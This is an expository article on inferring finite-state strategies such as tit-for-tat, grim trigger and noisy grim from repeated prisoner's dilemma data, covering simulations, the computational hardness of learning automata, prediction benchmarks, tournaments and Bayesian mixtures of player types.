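A small error rate is enough because it makes play reach every part of the machine. A fairly large one does little harm because the most accurate machine adopts the more common move after each outcome. If a tit-for-tat player errs 40 per cent of the time and a transition occurs 500 times, the player should make the prescribed move about 300 times. The fit would go wrong only if that number fell below 250, which is more than four standard deviations lower. With 4,000 rounds, then, tit-for-tat should be recoverable at error rates well above 0.325.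 The failures just above that level probably come from the genetic search or from grim trigger.

Grim trigger is harder to observe because a player who starts defecting never stops. If an error-free grim-trigger player faces an opponent who moves at random (p = 0.5), half the time the opponent defects in round 1 and the player then defects until the end. In those cases, even a single supergame of 4,000 rounds would not show how the player responds to cc. Since the method recovered the strategy at this noise level, the "4,000 iterations of game play" were probably divided among many supergames, each starting the player in the first state again.

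The scoring also doesn't distinguish grim trigger from noisy grim, which matters for human play. The two machines have the same six identifiable elements, so a program that returned noisy grim for a grim-trigger player would get a perfect score. When the player makes mistakes, the data can separate the two, but the simulations did not count the element that separates them. They therefore don't show whether the method would report noisy grim for people who are playing grim trigger.

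### From simulated to laboratory play

Laboratory supergames are much shorter than 4,000 rounds. At a continuation probability of 4/5 they last five rounds on average. Suppose that an error-free tit-for-tat player meets a tit-for-tat opponent who errs 5 per cent of the time, and that the supergame lasts exactly five rounds. The chance that the record shows the player's response to each outcome is then:

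| Outcome | Chance of seeing the response in one supergame |
|---|---|
| cc | 95 per cent or more |
| cd | 19 per cent |
| dc | 14 per cent |
| dd | 1 per cent |

Even after fifty such supergames, there is a 62 per cent chance that the researcher has never seen the response to dd.

Real opponents defect far more often than this, as the first-round choices in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey show. Experimenters can also add errors on purpose to reveal more of each strategy. Nay and Gilligan give this as the reason the computer reversed some choices in the experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber.

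Still, a single person may reach some transitions only a handful of times. If the person departs from the machine in one round out of five, as noisy grim's 82 per cent accuracy would imply, a transition that occurs once will be inferred wrongly 20 per cent of the time. The error rate falls to 10 per cent with three occurrences and 6 per cent with five. A machine with four such transitions, each seen five times, would have at least one wrong more than a fifth of the time. Pooling many people's play solves the shortage of data, but the fitted machine may then describe a mixture that no one plays.

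The simulations were easier than real play in other ways too. Both target strategies have two states, and the program searched for two-state machines. That search could not have recovered tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row and needs three states. The simulations also didn't test whether cross-validation finds the right number of states.

The error probability was the same in every state, but people's error rates may differ by state. Suppose someone follows no machine and instead cooperates at random, with probability 0.9 after cc, 1/3 after cd or dc, and 0.1 after dd. The most accurate two-state machine for this person is noisy grim, and with more data the method would only select it more consistently. Successful recovery therefore shows that the method can find a machine when a player uses one, but not that a player uses one. Recovery tests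 of Bayesian methods and of estimation from a fixed list also start from players whose strategies the researcher has specified.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest machine

Computer scientists have studied the same problem outside game theory. Edward Moore, after whom Moore machines are named, proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine, because some other machine would have given the same results. For example, a large enough machine could play tit-for-tat for 4,000 rounds and then defect for good. A researcher therefore has to limit the number of states or look for the smallest machine that fits the observed play.

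Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine that fits the data is NP-hard. Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, showed that even a fairly small machine is hard to find. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a machine whose number of states is at most the square, the cube, or any other fixed power of the smallest possible number.

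These results allow the data to be any collection of sequences, but a supergame is one continuous run that shows the player's move at every step. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) proved in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* that the problem remains NP-complete for a single run of a Moore machine with two inputs and two outputs, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

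The proof uses graph colouring, the problem of colouring points with as few colours as possible so that points joined by a line have different colours. To build a small machine, a learner must decide which moments in the record share a state. Two moments can share a state only if the same later inputs never lead to different outputs. The proof constructs a run in which certain moments represent the points, and two of these moments cannot share a state if a line joins their points. A method that always found the smallest machine would therefore solve the colouring problem. Dumitru and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could find a machine close to the smallest size from a single run.

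All this concerns what happens as machines gain more states, and it assumes that players make no mistakes. A computer can check every two-state strategy, so the evidence in the data limits which of them can be recovered.

### Choosing the opponent's moves

The problem becomes much easier if the record covers every input sequence up to some length. Pitt and Warmuth credit Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yan Barzdin with an efficient algorithm for this case. They add that Dana Angluin found the problem becomes hard again if even a small fraction of those sequences is missing.

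An experimenter could collect complete data on short supergames by having a computer opponent play every possible sequence of moves. In a five-round supergame, the player can respond only to the opponent's first four moves, which have 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences. Sixteen supergames, one for each sequence, would show an error-free player's entire plan for five rounds. If the player's strategy has two states, four supergames of three rounds are enough to identify it, with the opponent opening CC, CD, DC and DD. With real participants, each sequence would need several repetitions to average out mistakes, and the strategy would have to stay the same throughout.

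Angluin also devised an algorithm, called L\*, for a learner who can ask questions. University of Oxford's *DFA learning* describes the two kinds of question it uses:

- **Membership query:** the learner chooses an input sequence and asks whether the unknown machine accepts it.
- **Equivalence query:** the learner proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a sequence on which it is wrong.

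The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the teacher's counterexamples. In the prisoner's dilemma, a membership query means playing a chosen series of moves and watching what the participant does next. An equivalence query has no direct counterpart, because participants can't reliably confirm a diagram of their own strategy.

*Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* describes a way to learn an automaton without equivalence queries. The learner feeds the machine random inputs until it has probably visited every state, then restarts it and uses the results to choose further inputs. An opponent who makes mistakes supplies inputs much like these random ones, and each new supergame is a restart. Restarts are essential for learning grim trigger, because once it starts defecting, no sequence of moves brings it back to cooperation.

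A player inside the game can learn in a similar way, but its tests can lose it points. *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch 1996) describes a program that infers an automaton from an opponent's moves and then finds the best strategy against it. Carmel and Markovitch (1998) had the program keep several possible models of the opponent, with a probability for each, and value a move both for its payoff and for what it would reveal. This did better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than other ways of exploring. A badly chosen test can lose many points. With the payoffs used here, defecting once to test for grim trigger gains one point immediately but, if the opponent does play it, loses two in every later round.

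### Strategies that people infer from a record

People playing the game face the same inference problem, since their best move depends on the opponent's strategy. Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013), in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, gave 46 participants nine ten-round records and asked them to draw the machine most likely to have produced one player's moves, using states and arrows on a screen. Participants could test a machine against the record as often as they liked. The software allowed at most five states, so nobody could use one state for each round.

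One record, chosen at random, determined each participant's pay. They earned $2 for every round of it that their machine reproduced and another $5 if the machine exactly matched someone else's in the room. The bonus gave them a reason to choose a strategy that others would also think of.

Participants easily found the always-cooperate and always-defect strategies. Forty of the 46 drew always-cooperate when the player had cooperated throughout, and 39 drew always-defect when the player had defected throughout. Tit-for-tat was found by 23 participants, and its variant that opens with defection by 24. Only 17 found a strategy that cooperates for three rounds and then defects for good, regardless of the opponent.

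In other records, two or more of the experimenters' candidate strategies fitted equally well. "Count four" cooperates for four rounds and defects in every later round.

| Opponent's moves | Player's moves | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Count four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCCDCDDCCD | CCCCDDDDDD | 23 | does not fit | 4 |
| CCCDDDDDDD | CCCCDDDDDD | 21 | 11 | 1 |
| CCCCDDDDDD | CCCCCDDDDD | 18 | 12 | does not fit |

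In the first of these records, the opponent first defects in round 4, so a player who is punishing that defection and a player who is counting rounds both start to defect in round 5. Participants strongly preferred the punishment explanation. Simplicity may explain part of this preference, since grim trigger needs two states and count four needs five. It can't explain why more participants drew grim trigger than tit-for-tat, which also needs two states. In the last record, that difference was too small to rule out chance.

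One record contained a mistake. The opponent played CCCDDDDDDD and the player CCCCDDDCDD, so grim trigger, tit-for-tat and count four all wrongly predicted defection in round 8. Only 13 participants submitted one of these three strategies despite the error. Seven chose grim trigger, six chose tit-for-tat and none chose count four. The other 33 submitted different strategies, with four states on average, and Cusson and Engle-Warnick suspect that they were overfitting.

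A four-state machine reproduces this record perfectly. It cooperates until the opponent defects, defects for three rounds, and then cooperates again. If the error probability is 0.05, the record is 19 times as likely under this machine as under tit-for-tat with one slip. But there are more than a million ways to draw a four-state machine on the participants' screen and only 64 ways to draw a two-state one, so a perfect fit by one four-state machine is weak evidence that the player was using it.

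## The machine found in human play, compared with tit-for-tat

Unlike in a simulation, researchers don't know the strategy that produced human play, so they test a fitted machine by how well it predicts choices left out of the fitting. Nay and Gilligan ran this test on 135,388 choices that Nay had collected from five research groups' experiments, all of which paid participants real money. They fitted a two-state machine to 108,305 of the choices and compared its predictions for the other 27,083 with those of tit-for-tat, grim trigger and 16 more strategies from the study by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber.

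| Strategy | Unseen choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Noisy grim (fitted) | 82 per cent |
| Tit-for-tat | 77 per cent |
| Grim trigger | 72 per cent |
| The 16 other designed strategies | 46 to 77 per cent |
| Guessing at random | 50 per cent |

### A rule that looks back one round

The two rows of noisy grim's table are identical, so the next state never depends on the current one. The machine is therefore the memory-one rule "cooperate only if both players just cooperated", with cooperation in the first round. The search could also have returned a machine that remembers older events, as grim trigger does.

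Tit-for-tat and noisy grim disagree only after dc, when the player has just defected against a cooperator. Tit-for-tat ignores the player's own last move, so it predicts cooperation, while noisy grim predicts another defection. The whole five-point gap must come from these rounds. In the test data, players therefore defected again after dc about 1,350 more times than they returned to cooperation.

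Grim trigger and noisy grim differ only after a mistake, when a player in the defecting state cooperates by accident and the opponent cooperates too. A noisy-grim player then goes back to cooperating, while a grim-trigger player keeps defecting. If either player's defection sets off grim trigger, the two rules differ only in rounds that follow cc in a supergame with an earlier defection. The ten-point gap between them therefore means that at least a tenth of the test choices, about 2,700, came after a pair had returned to mutual cooperation. Accidents at a rate of a few per cent would produce far fewer such choices, so this is strong evidence against the idea that most people punish for good.

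### Scoring the rule on a larger data set

Noisy grim depends only on the last outcome, so its accuracy can be calculated from a table of how often people cooperate after each outcome. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) gives such a table for 232,298 choices by 2,612 people in 161 laboratory sessions. All the supergames had a random end, and the computer never reversed anyone's move.

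| Last outcome | Choices | Cooperated | Noisy grim predicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 64,830 | 47.1% | C | 47.1% |
| cc | 59,436 | 96.6% | C | 96.6% |
| cd | 16,704 | 30.6% | D | 69.4% |
| dc | 16,704 | 33.2% | D | 66.8% |
| dd | 74,624 | 5.2% | D | 94.8% |

After the first round, noisy grim predicts the more common move in every row, so no other memory-one rule can predict these choices more accurately. It gets 90.1 per cent of them right. Including first rounds, its accuracy is 78.1 per cent, and tit-for-tat's is 75.7 per cent. The order is the same as in Nay and Gilligan's test, but the gap is half as large because only 7 per cent of these choices follow dc.

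Most of the difference between 78 and 82 per cent probably comes from the share of choices made in first rounds. That share is 28 per cent in this data set but only 19 per cent in the 168,386 choices that Nay and Vorobeychik (2016) assembled for *Predicting Human Cooperation*, which add three more research groups to the original five. If noisy grim is right about half the time in first rounds and 90.1 per cent of the time afterwards, a 19 per cent share gives an overall accuracy of 82 per cent. The two data sets have only some experiments in common, so the closeness of the match is partly luck.

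### How impressive is 82 per cent?

In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data people defected in 56 per cent of rounds, so even a machine that always defects predicts better than a coin toss. Predicting that people will repeat their own last choice is a harder benchmark to beat. According to the online appendix, this rule is right 84.6 per cent of the time, which is better than noisy grim does on the same data.

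The naive rule wins only because it predicts first rounds better. In later rounds, the table implies that it is right 86.2 per cent of the time, four percentage points less than noisy grim. Its overall accuracy of 84.6 per cent therefore implies that it is right in about 80 per cent of first rounds, where noisy grim does no better than chance. People differ in how they open a supergame, but each person is fairly consistent, and a machine that starts every supergame in the same state cannot use that consistency.

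Nay and Gilligan do not say whether choices from the same participant, or even the same supergame, could appear in both the fitting set and the test set. This probably makes little difference for noisy grim, because a search among 482 possible behaviours can hardly overfit 108,305 choices, and the machine is too small to memorise individual people. It could matter more for grim trigger's 72 per cent. If the test set contained scattered single rounds, a program running grim trigger through them would have missed some of the defections that should have set it off.

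The test also says little about new games, because the unseen choices came from the same mixture of experiments as the rest. Nay and Vorobeychik list 17 versions of the game from the five groups, and these differ greatly:

- Expected length ranged from two rounds to ten. Some supergames had a fixed length, so participants knew when the last round was coming.
- In some versions chance affected the payoffs, and cooperation was much lower there. In Bereby-Meyer and Roth's experiment it was 35 per cent with random payoffs and 60 per cent without.
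- In others the computer reversed up to one move in eight.
- Overall cooperation ranged from 10 to 78 per cent.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's appendix suggests that pooling such games does less harm than one might expect. They split their data by how far the continuation probability exceeds the level at which grim trigger becomes worthwhile against an opponent equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. People cooperated on 32 per cent of first moves in the less favourable half and 70 per cent in the more favourable half, but their responses to each later outcome hardly differed. After cc, for example, they cooperated 95 per cent of the time in one half and 97 per cent in the other.

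Noisy grim's accuracy after the first round is therefore about 90 per cent in both halves. Including first rounds, it is 70 per cent in the less favourable half and 86 per cent in the other. So using one machine for every game reduces accuracy a lot in the opening move and little afterwards, at least when the computer leaves people's moves unchanged. When the computer reversed some moves, Nay's separate fits often needed four states.

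### Models that use more information

Nay and Vorobeychik dealt with the first round directly. They fitted two logistic regressions, which are formulas that turn a weighted sum of predictors into a probability. One covers first rounds and uses only the rules of the game, including the continuation probability and two ratios of the payoffs:

r₁ = (R − P)/(T − S) and r₂ = (R − S)/(T − S).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, these are 0.5 and 0.75. The regression for later rounds also includes both players' last moves and the round number.

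Their test was stricter than Nay and Gilligan's. They left out one of 30 versions of the game, fitted the model to the other 29, predicted every choice in the missing one, and repeated this for each version. The model predicted 68 per cent of first-round choices and 86 per cent of later choices correctly. The average, weighted by the number of choices, is between 82 and 83 per cent. This is about the same as noisy grim's accuracy, but for games that were not used to fit the model.

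In later rounds, the model's accuracy depends mostly on the players' last moves. Without them, it fell from 86 to 68 per cent. The player's own last move was the strongest single predictor. A leading theory of learning in games, in which people gradually come to favour moves that have earned high payoffs, was 62 per cent accurate, no better than a prediction from average cooperation alone.

Nay's earlier neural networks predicted 90 per cent of choices correctly, using more than 60 predictors and a different set of unseen choices. In a related model, Nay found that the ten most important predictors were the two players' last moves and the moves that variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger would have made. After the first round, tit-for-tat's move is the opponent's last move, so some of these predictors duplicate information about the last outcome.

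Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, later used the same 168,386 choices. They selected 8,257 nine-round records and trained a small neural network that carries information from round to round. They report a mean squared error of 0.12 for the network and 0.75 for Nay and Vorobeychik's regression. If a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the network was right 88 per cent of the time and the regression 25 per cent, far worse than guessing. The comparison is hard to believe because the same regression was right 86 per cent of the time after the first round in its original test. Lin and colleagues probably applied it incorrectly, but the network's figure is plausible.

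The best comparison for noisy grim is with the models in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's appendix, because they predict the same people's next moves and are always fitted to data from other participants.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| One memory-one rule for everybody | 79.7% |
| Repeat the person's last choice | 84.6% |
| Mixture of 11 listed strategies | 88.2% |
| Boosted decision trees, last round only | 90.8% |
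| Boosted decision trees, last three rounds | 90.9% |

The 79.7 per cent in the top row is what noisy grim would score on these data if it opened with defection, the slightly more common first move. The mixture does better because it uses a person's earlier choices to estimate which of the 11 strategies that person is likely to follow. Boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no questions, score close to 91 per cent. Giving them three rounds of history instead of one raises their score by only a tenth of a point, which fits the finding that noisy grim's two rows are the same.

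Zhu, Peterson, Enke and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, had 4,900 people each play 20 different one-shot games and found that a neural network predicted their choices better than leading theories. Because each game was played only once, the data can't show how people respond to earlier rounds. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests whether general-purpose AI models can predict a player's next move from the history of play in several games, including trust and public-goods games. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small language models with human players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and none matched the human rate of cooperation.

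The closest successor to Nay and Gilligan's method is in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026). They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the ones that score well. The data were 129,087 choices by 411 people playing repeated rock-paper-scissors against 15 programmed opponents. Nay and Gilligan limited complexity by fixing the number of states, whereas Wang and colleagues rewarded programs both for predicting unseen choices and for being easy to read. The resulting programs predicted better than the existing models they were tested against. The simplest of the best programs for human players keeps a running value for each move and a model of the opponent, so it is much more elaborate than a two-state machine.

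### Noisy grim as a player

A rule that predicts people well might still earn little when somebody plays it. Suppose two players both use noisy grim, and each makes the wrong move with probability ε in every round. After cc both intend to cooperate, and both succeed with probability (1 − ε)². After any other outcome both intend to defect, so cc occurs only if both slip at once, which has probability ε². If x is the share of rounds that end in cc in the long run, then

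x = x(1 − ε)² + (1 − x)ε².

Collecting the terms in x gives 2εx = ε², so x = ε/2.

With an error probability of 0.05, the two players are in mutual cooperation only 2.5 per cent of the time. Cooperation breaks down with probability 0.0975 in each round, so a spell of it lasts about ten rounds. Restoring it takes two simultaneous mistakes, which happen once in 400 rounds. More careful players cooperate even less in the long run. Halving the error probability also halves the share of time spent in mutual cooperation, because the mistakes that end cooperation become about half as frequent while the double mistakes that restore it become a quarter as frequent.

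When two tit-for-tat players sometimes make mistakes, both cooperate in 25 per cent of rounds in the long run, whatever the error probability. Each copies the other's last move, so a move passes back and forth between them and each mistake reverses it. This produces two independent chains of moves, each at "cooperate" half the time.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players do much better. Both intend to cooperate if their last moves matched and to defect if the moves differed. Either way, their next moves will match if both carry out the intention or both slip, which has probability (1 − ε)² + ε², or 0.905. Mutual cooperation therefore occurs with probability 0.905 × 0.95² + 0.095 × 0.05², about 82 per cent.

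The table also gives average payoffs for the game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the grim-trigger row, a defection by either player sets off the trigger.

| Both players use | cc in the long run | cc over the first five rounds | Long-run payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 82% | 83% | 2.73 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 76% | 2.00 |
| Noisy grim | 2.5% | 74% | 1.15 |
| Grim trigger | 0.25% | 74% | 1.10 |

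Noisy grim does almost as well as tit-for-tat over five rounds, the expected length of a supergame at a continuation probability of 4/5. The long-run figures matter for long computer matches, but a laboratory participant would lose little by playing noisy grim against another noisy grim player.

The calculation also shows that simulating people with the fitted machine, one of the uses Nay and Gilligan propose for their method, can understate how often pairs return to cooperation. After a round in which one player cooperated and the other defected, people cooperate roughly a third of the time. If the two players choose independently, both will cooperate in the next round about 10 per cent of the time. Two simulated noisy-grim players with a 5 per cent error rate would do so 0.25 per cent of the time. The machine reproduces the more common response, defection, but rarely produces the cooperation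 through which many pairs recover. Nay and Vorobeychik's simulations avoid this problem because their players cooperate with the estimated probabilities. In those simulations, 18 per cent of later moves were cooperative when all players were made to defect in the first round, and 68 per cent were when all cooperated.

Predicting how people play is therefore a different goal from playing well, and a rule that plays well at one error rate or match length may do badly at another.

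### Machines evolved to score points

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, searched for strategies much as Nay and Gilligan did, but measured fitness by points. They evolved finite-state machines, lookup tables and neural networks against a library of more than 170 strategies. The default search ran for 500 generations of 40 candidates and kept the best ten from each generation. They then entered the resulting strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies with 200 rounds per match, and repeated the tournament 50,000 times.

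The eleven strategies with the highest median scores had all been trained. A 16-state machine came third with 2.95 points a round, just below the 3 points for steady mutual cooperation. The leading strategies never defected first, but they exploited weak opponents. Tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 runs of the tournament.

The ranking changed when 5 per cent of moves were reversed. The 16-state machine trained without errors fell to tenth place, while a 16-state machine trained with errors came third. DBS, a designed program that models its opponent and tries to distinguish accidents from real changes in behaviour, ranked above both. Which machine scores the most points therefore depends on the conditions in which the machines evolved.

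When Harper and colleagues trained a deterministic memory-one rule to play well, the result was "cooperate after cc, otherwise defect", which is also the one of the 16 such rules that best predicts people. The agreement disappears when the rule may randomise. Their best randomising memory-one strategy cooperates with probability 1 after cc, 0.52 after cd, 0 after dc and 0.12 after dd. It forgives about half of the opponent's defections when it has itself cooperated, but it always defects again after exploiting a cooperator, whereas people switch to cooperating about a third of the time.

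Grim trigger's results in the tournament with errors show why points and wins should be counted separately. The library's version, called Grudger, outscored its opponent in about 156 of its 175 matches, and only three strategies won more. But it finished outside the top 15 by average score because its payoffs were low in most of the matches it won.

Tournament rankings also depend on which strategies enter. To reduce this dependence, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*) ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. Some tournaments had a fixed length, some a random end, some errors, and some both errors and a random end. No strategy did well in all of them. Tit-for-tat was not among the 15 best in any of the four types, although it had won both of Axelrod's tournaments against far fewer opponents.

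Grudger came tenth in tournaments with a random end and eighth in those that also had errors, when the probabilities of ending and of error were both at most 0.1. The second ranking is based on only 117 tournaments. Laboratory supergames usually have a random end, so a player who bears grudges may do better there than the long-run calculation for two noisy-grim players suggests.

Glynatsi and colleagues also recorded how often tournament winners cooperated after each outcome. Like people, winners nearly always cooperated after cc and seldom did after dd. After cd, winners' cooperation rates clustered around one half, though many winners of tournaments with a random end never cooperated. People cooperate after cd 31 per cent of the time, so they are less forgiving than the typical winner of a long match and more forgiving than many winners of short ones.

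## Inferring the number of states and of player types

Suppose that 60 per cent of players use tit-for-tat, the other 40 per cent always defect, and nobody makes mistakes. When two tit-for-tat players meet, every round is cc. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the first round is cd for one and dc for the other, and both defect from then on. If a researcher pools all the choices, no machine predicts them better than one that cooperates in the first round and then only after cc. This machine is noisy grim, which Nay and Gilligan fitted to human play, but nobody in this population uses it. It mispredicts only the defectors' first moves, so it is 92 per cent accurate in five-round supergames.

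Real players don't divide so neatly, but fitting one machine to everybody can still hide such a mixture. Most people's records are too short to fit separately, so a researcher can instead assume that the population contains a few types of player, and infer how many types there are, which machine each type uses and which players belong to each type.

Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, grouped the players before fitting anything. Of their 188 participants, who each played 100 rounds, 92 kept the same partner throughout. A clustering program grouped these 92 by how often they had experienced each outcome. It found three groups of about 30, one with mostly cc, one with mostly dd and one with a mixture. It then split the groups by how people responded, which gave eight subgroups. But outcomes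 depend on the partner as well as the player. A tit-for-tat player would land in the first group with a cooperative partner and in the second with a defector, so the number of groups is not the number of strategies.

### Giving every machine a probability

Bayesian methods estimate the types and their machines together. They rest on Bayes' rule:

P(machine | moves) ∝ P(moves | machine) × P(machine).

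The last factor, the prior, is the probability the researcher gives a machine before seeing any data. The middle factor, the likelihood, measures how well the machine accounts for the moves. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is the posterior. The posterior shows how much more probable the leading machine is than the others, whereas a genetic algorithm returns only a single machine.

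The prior can also penalise complexity. Cusson and Engle-Warnick gave their participants one record with a mistake in it. A certain four-state machine fits this record perfectly and makes it 19 times as likely as tit-for-tat with one slip does. Suppose that a researcher gives two-state and four-state machines equal total prior probability, and divides each total equally among the ways to draw those machines on the participants' screen. There are 64 ways to draw a two-state machine and 1,048,576 ways to draw a four-state one, so each two-state drawing has 16,384 times the prior probability of each four-state drawing. The four-state machine has six equivalent drawings, which number its last three states differently, so the prior probability of tit-for-tat is about 2,700 times that of the four-state machine. Dividing by 19 to account for the record leaves tit-for-tat about 140 times as probable.

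### A few types, each with its own machine

Engle-Warnick and colleagues allow for one, two or three types of player, each with a machine of one, two or three states. Each player keeps the same machine in all their supergames. The transitions are deterministic and depend on both players' moves, but the moves are random, and each state has its own probability of cooperating. A state that cooperates 95 per cent of the time is a cooperating state with a few slips, while one that cooperates 40 per cent of the time is neither a cooperating nor a defecting state.

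The likelihood of the whole data set is

P(data) = ∏ₛ Σₖ πₖ ∏ₜ μₖ(aₛₜ ; qₖₛₜ).

Here s indexes players, k indexes types, and t indexes every round that player s played. The share of type k in the population is πₖ, the player's actual move is aₛₜ, and qₖₛₜ is the state that machine k would have reached given the play so far. The last term, μₖ, is the probability of that move in that state. For each player, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all the player's moves under each machine, then averages these products across machines, weighting each machine by its share. It then multiplies the averages for all the players.

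The tit-for-tat player in the earlier example chose C, C, D, D, C, C against C, D, D, C, C, D. Suppose that half the population plays "85% tit-for-tat" and half "85% grim trigger", where each machine makes its prescribed move 85 per cent of the time. Tit-for-tat produces the record with probability 0.85⁶, or 0.377. Under grim trigger, rounds 5 and 6 are slips, so the probability is 0.85⁴ × 0.15², or 0.012. The record's probability in this population is the average of the two, 0.194, and the player is a tit-for-tat type with probability 0.97.

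Engle-Warnick and colleagues count each machine only once, however its states are numbered, by imposing three conditions:

- The starting state is state 1.
- Reading through the transitions state by state, the other states first appear in numerical order.
- Every state is reachable from the start.

This leaves 240 transition tables with two states. For three states the paper reports 343,000, but its formula gives 243,000. The prior gives each machine size a probability of one third and divides it equally among the tables of that size. The prior probability of a particular three-state table is therefore about a thousand times lower than that of a particular two-state table.

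The prior on the probability of cooperating in a state favours values near 0 and 1. If a player cooperated in c of the n rounds spent in a state, the estimate is (c + 0.6)/(n + 1.2). Nine cooperations in ten rounds give 0.86, a little closer to one half than the observed rate of 0.9.

### Sampling the combinations

The possible combinations of shares, machines and assignments are far too numerous to score one by one. Engle-Warnick and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk designed so that it visits each combination in proportion to its posterior probability. One round of the walk goes roughly as follows:

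1. Draw new shares for the types, given who currently belongs to each.
2. Draw a new type for each player, favouring types whose machines make that player's moves likely.
3. Propose a different machine for each type. Some proposals change one transition. Others build a new table entry by entry, favouring entries that fit the moves of the players assigned to the type.
4. Accept or reject the proposal according to how its posterior probability compares with the current machine's, allowing for how likely the program was to propose it.
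5. Draw a new cooperation probability for each state.

The walk sometimes accepts a less probable machine. For example, if changing one transition halves the machine's probability, the program accepts the change half the time. A genetic algorithm that always keeps its best machines is searching for the best one, but this walk also has to spend time on less probable machines, because the share of time it spends on a machine is the estimate of that machine's probability.

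The walk uses a fixed number of types, so the researchers compare one, two and three types by estimating how probable the data are under each, averaging over all the machines and shares.

### A recovery test with eight simulated players

To test the method, Engle-Warnick and colleagues simulated four players with 85% grim trigger and four with 85% tit-for-tat. Each played one supergame against each of eight opponents, who cooperated at random either 60% or 40% of the time. The continuation probability was 0.8, so each player made about 40 choices.

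Conditional on there being two types, the program gave the correct division of the eight players a probability of 0.995. The most probable machine for each type had the right transitions. The paper gives each machine a posterior probability of 0.892, compared with a prior probability of 0.0014 for any one two-state table. The figure for grim trigger must be an error, because the paper gives a probability of only 0.745 that this machine has two states. The estimated probabilities of making the prescribed move were between 0.86 and 0.88 in all four states, close to the true 0.85.

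The method did less well at counting types. It assigned a probability of 0.23 to two types, the true number, and 0.77 to three, although the third type usually had no players in it. Data from eight players cannot rule out a type that none of them belongs to. A random sample of eight will miss a type that makes up 10 per cent of the population 43 per cent of the time.

Even so, 0.77 is a higher probability for three types than the paper's other figures allow. If the third type is empty, the moves are as likely under three types as under two. The prior probability of a split into four, four and zero players under three types is 0.6 times that of a split into four and four under two. The paper's table of assignments gives the split with an empty third type a posterior probability of at least 0.52 under three types. Together, these figures limit the probability of three types to about 0.53, so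 two and three types are roughly equally probable given the data.

### Eight students in Montreal

In the human experiment, 44 students in Montreal played 20 supergames each, with a new opponent every time and a continuation probability of 0.8. The payoffs were T = 180, R = 90, P = 60 and S = 0. The analysis covers only the first of four sessions, according to a footnote, and the tables list eight students. The results therefore come from eight people who made about 100 choices each.

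The program again gave one type a probability of zero. It gave two types 0.28 and three types 0.72, but the calculation above limits the probability of three types to about 0.56. With two types, five students belong to one and three to the other. In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022) reanalysed 12 experiments and settled on three types.

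The five students' machine almost certainly has three states. The table shows its most probable form, with question marks where the data cannot determine the transition.

| State | Chance of cooperating | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cautious (start) | 0.42 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, defecting | 0.03 | ? | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, cooperating | 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 3 | ? |

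Both question marks follow moves that the player almost never makes in that state. Filling them in every possible way gives nine tables with a combined probability of 0.525. Another twelve similar tables bring the total to 0.835, and all 21 agree on eight of the twelve transitions.

State 1 is a buffer between states 2 and 3. If the opponent defects once during mutual cooperation, the player moves to state 1 and cooperates with probability 0.42. If the opponent then defects again, the player moves to state 2, and if the opponent cooperates, the player returns to state 3. A player in state 2 likewise cooperates reliably only after the opponent cooperates twice in a row.

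The 0.42 probability of opening with cooperation more likely comes from individual students opening differently in different supergames than from some of the five always opening with cooperation and others never doing so. The program could have put students with such fixed openings in a third type, but it left that type almost empty. Students may have varied their openings at random or because they were learning, and the model cannot distinguish these because it ignores the order of the supergames. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that learning matters in their 100-round games, where some groups differed mainly in the first 25 rounds and later behaved alike. Two of their participants first explored, then defected together for 50 rounds, and finally cooperated for the last 25.

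The machine inferred for the other three students cooperates with probability 0.02 in its starting state and 0.98 in its second state. It mostly copies the opponent's last move, so it resembles tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. Two states are only slightly more probable than three (0.54 versus 0.46).

Engle-Warnick and colleagues conclude that these strategies do not punish defection harshly enough to sustain cooperation in equilibrium. Using the table's estimates for the five students' machine, an opponent who always cooperates expects about 380 points in a supergame. An opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting expects about 490, because one cooperative move is enough to make up for each defection.

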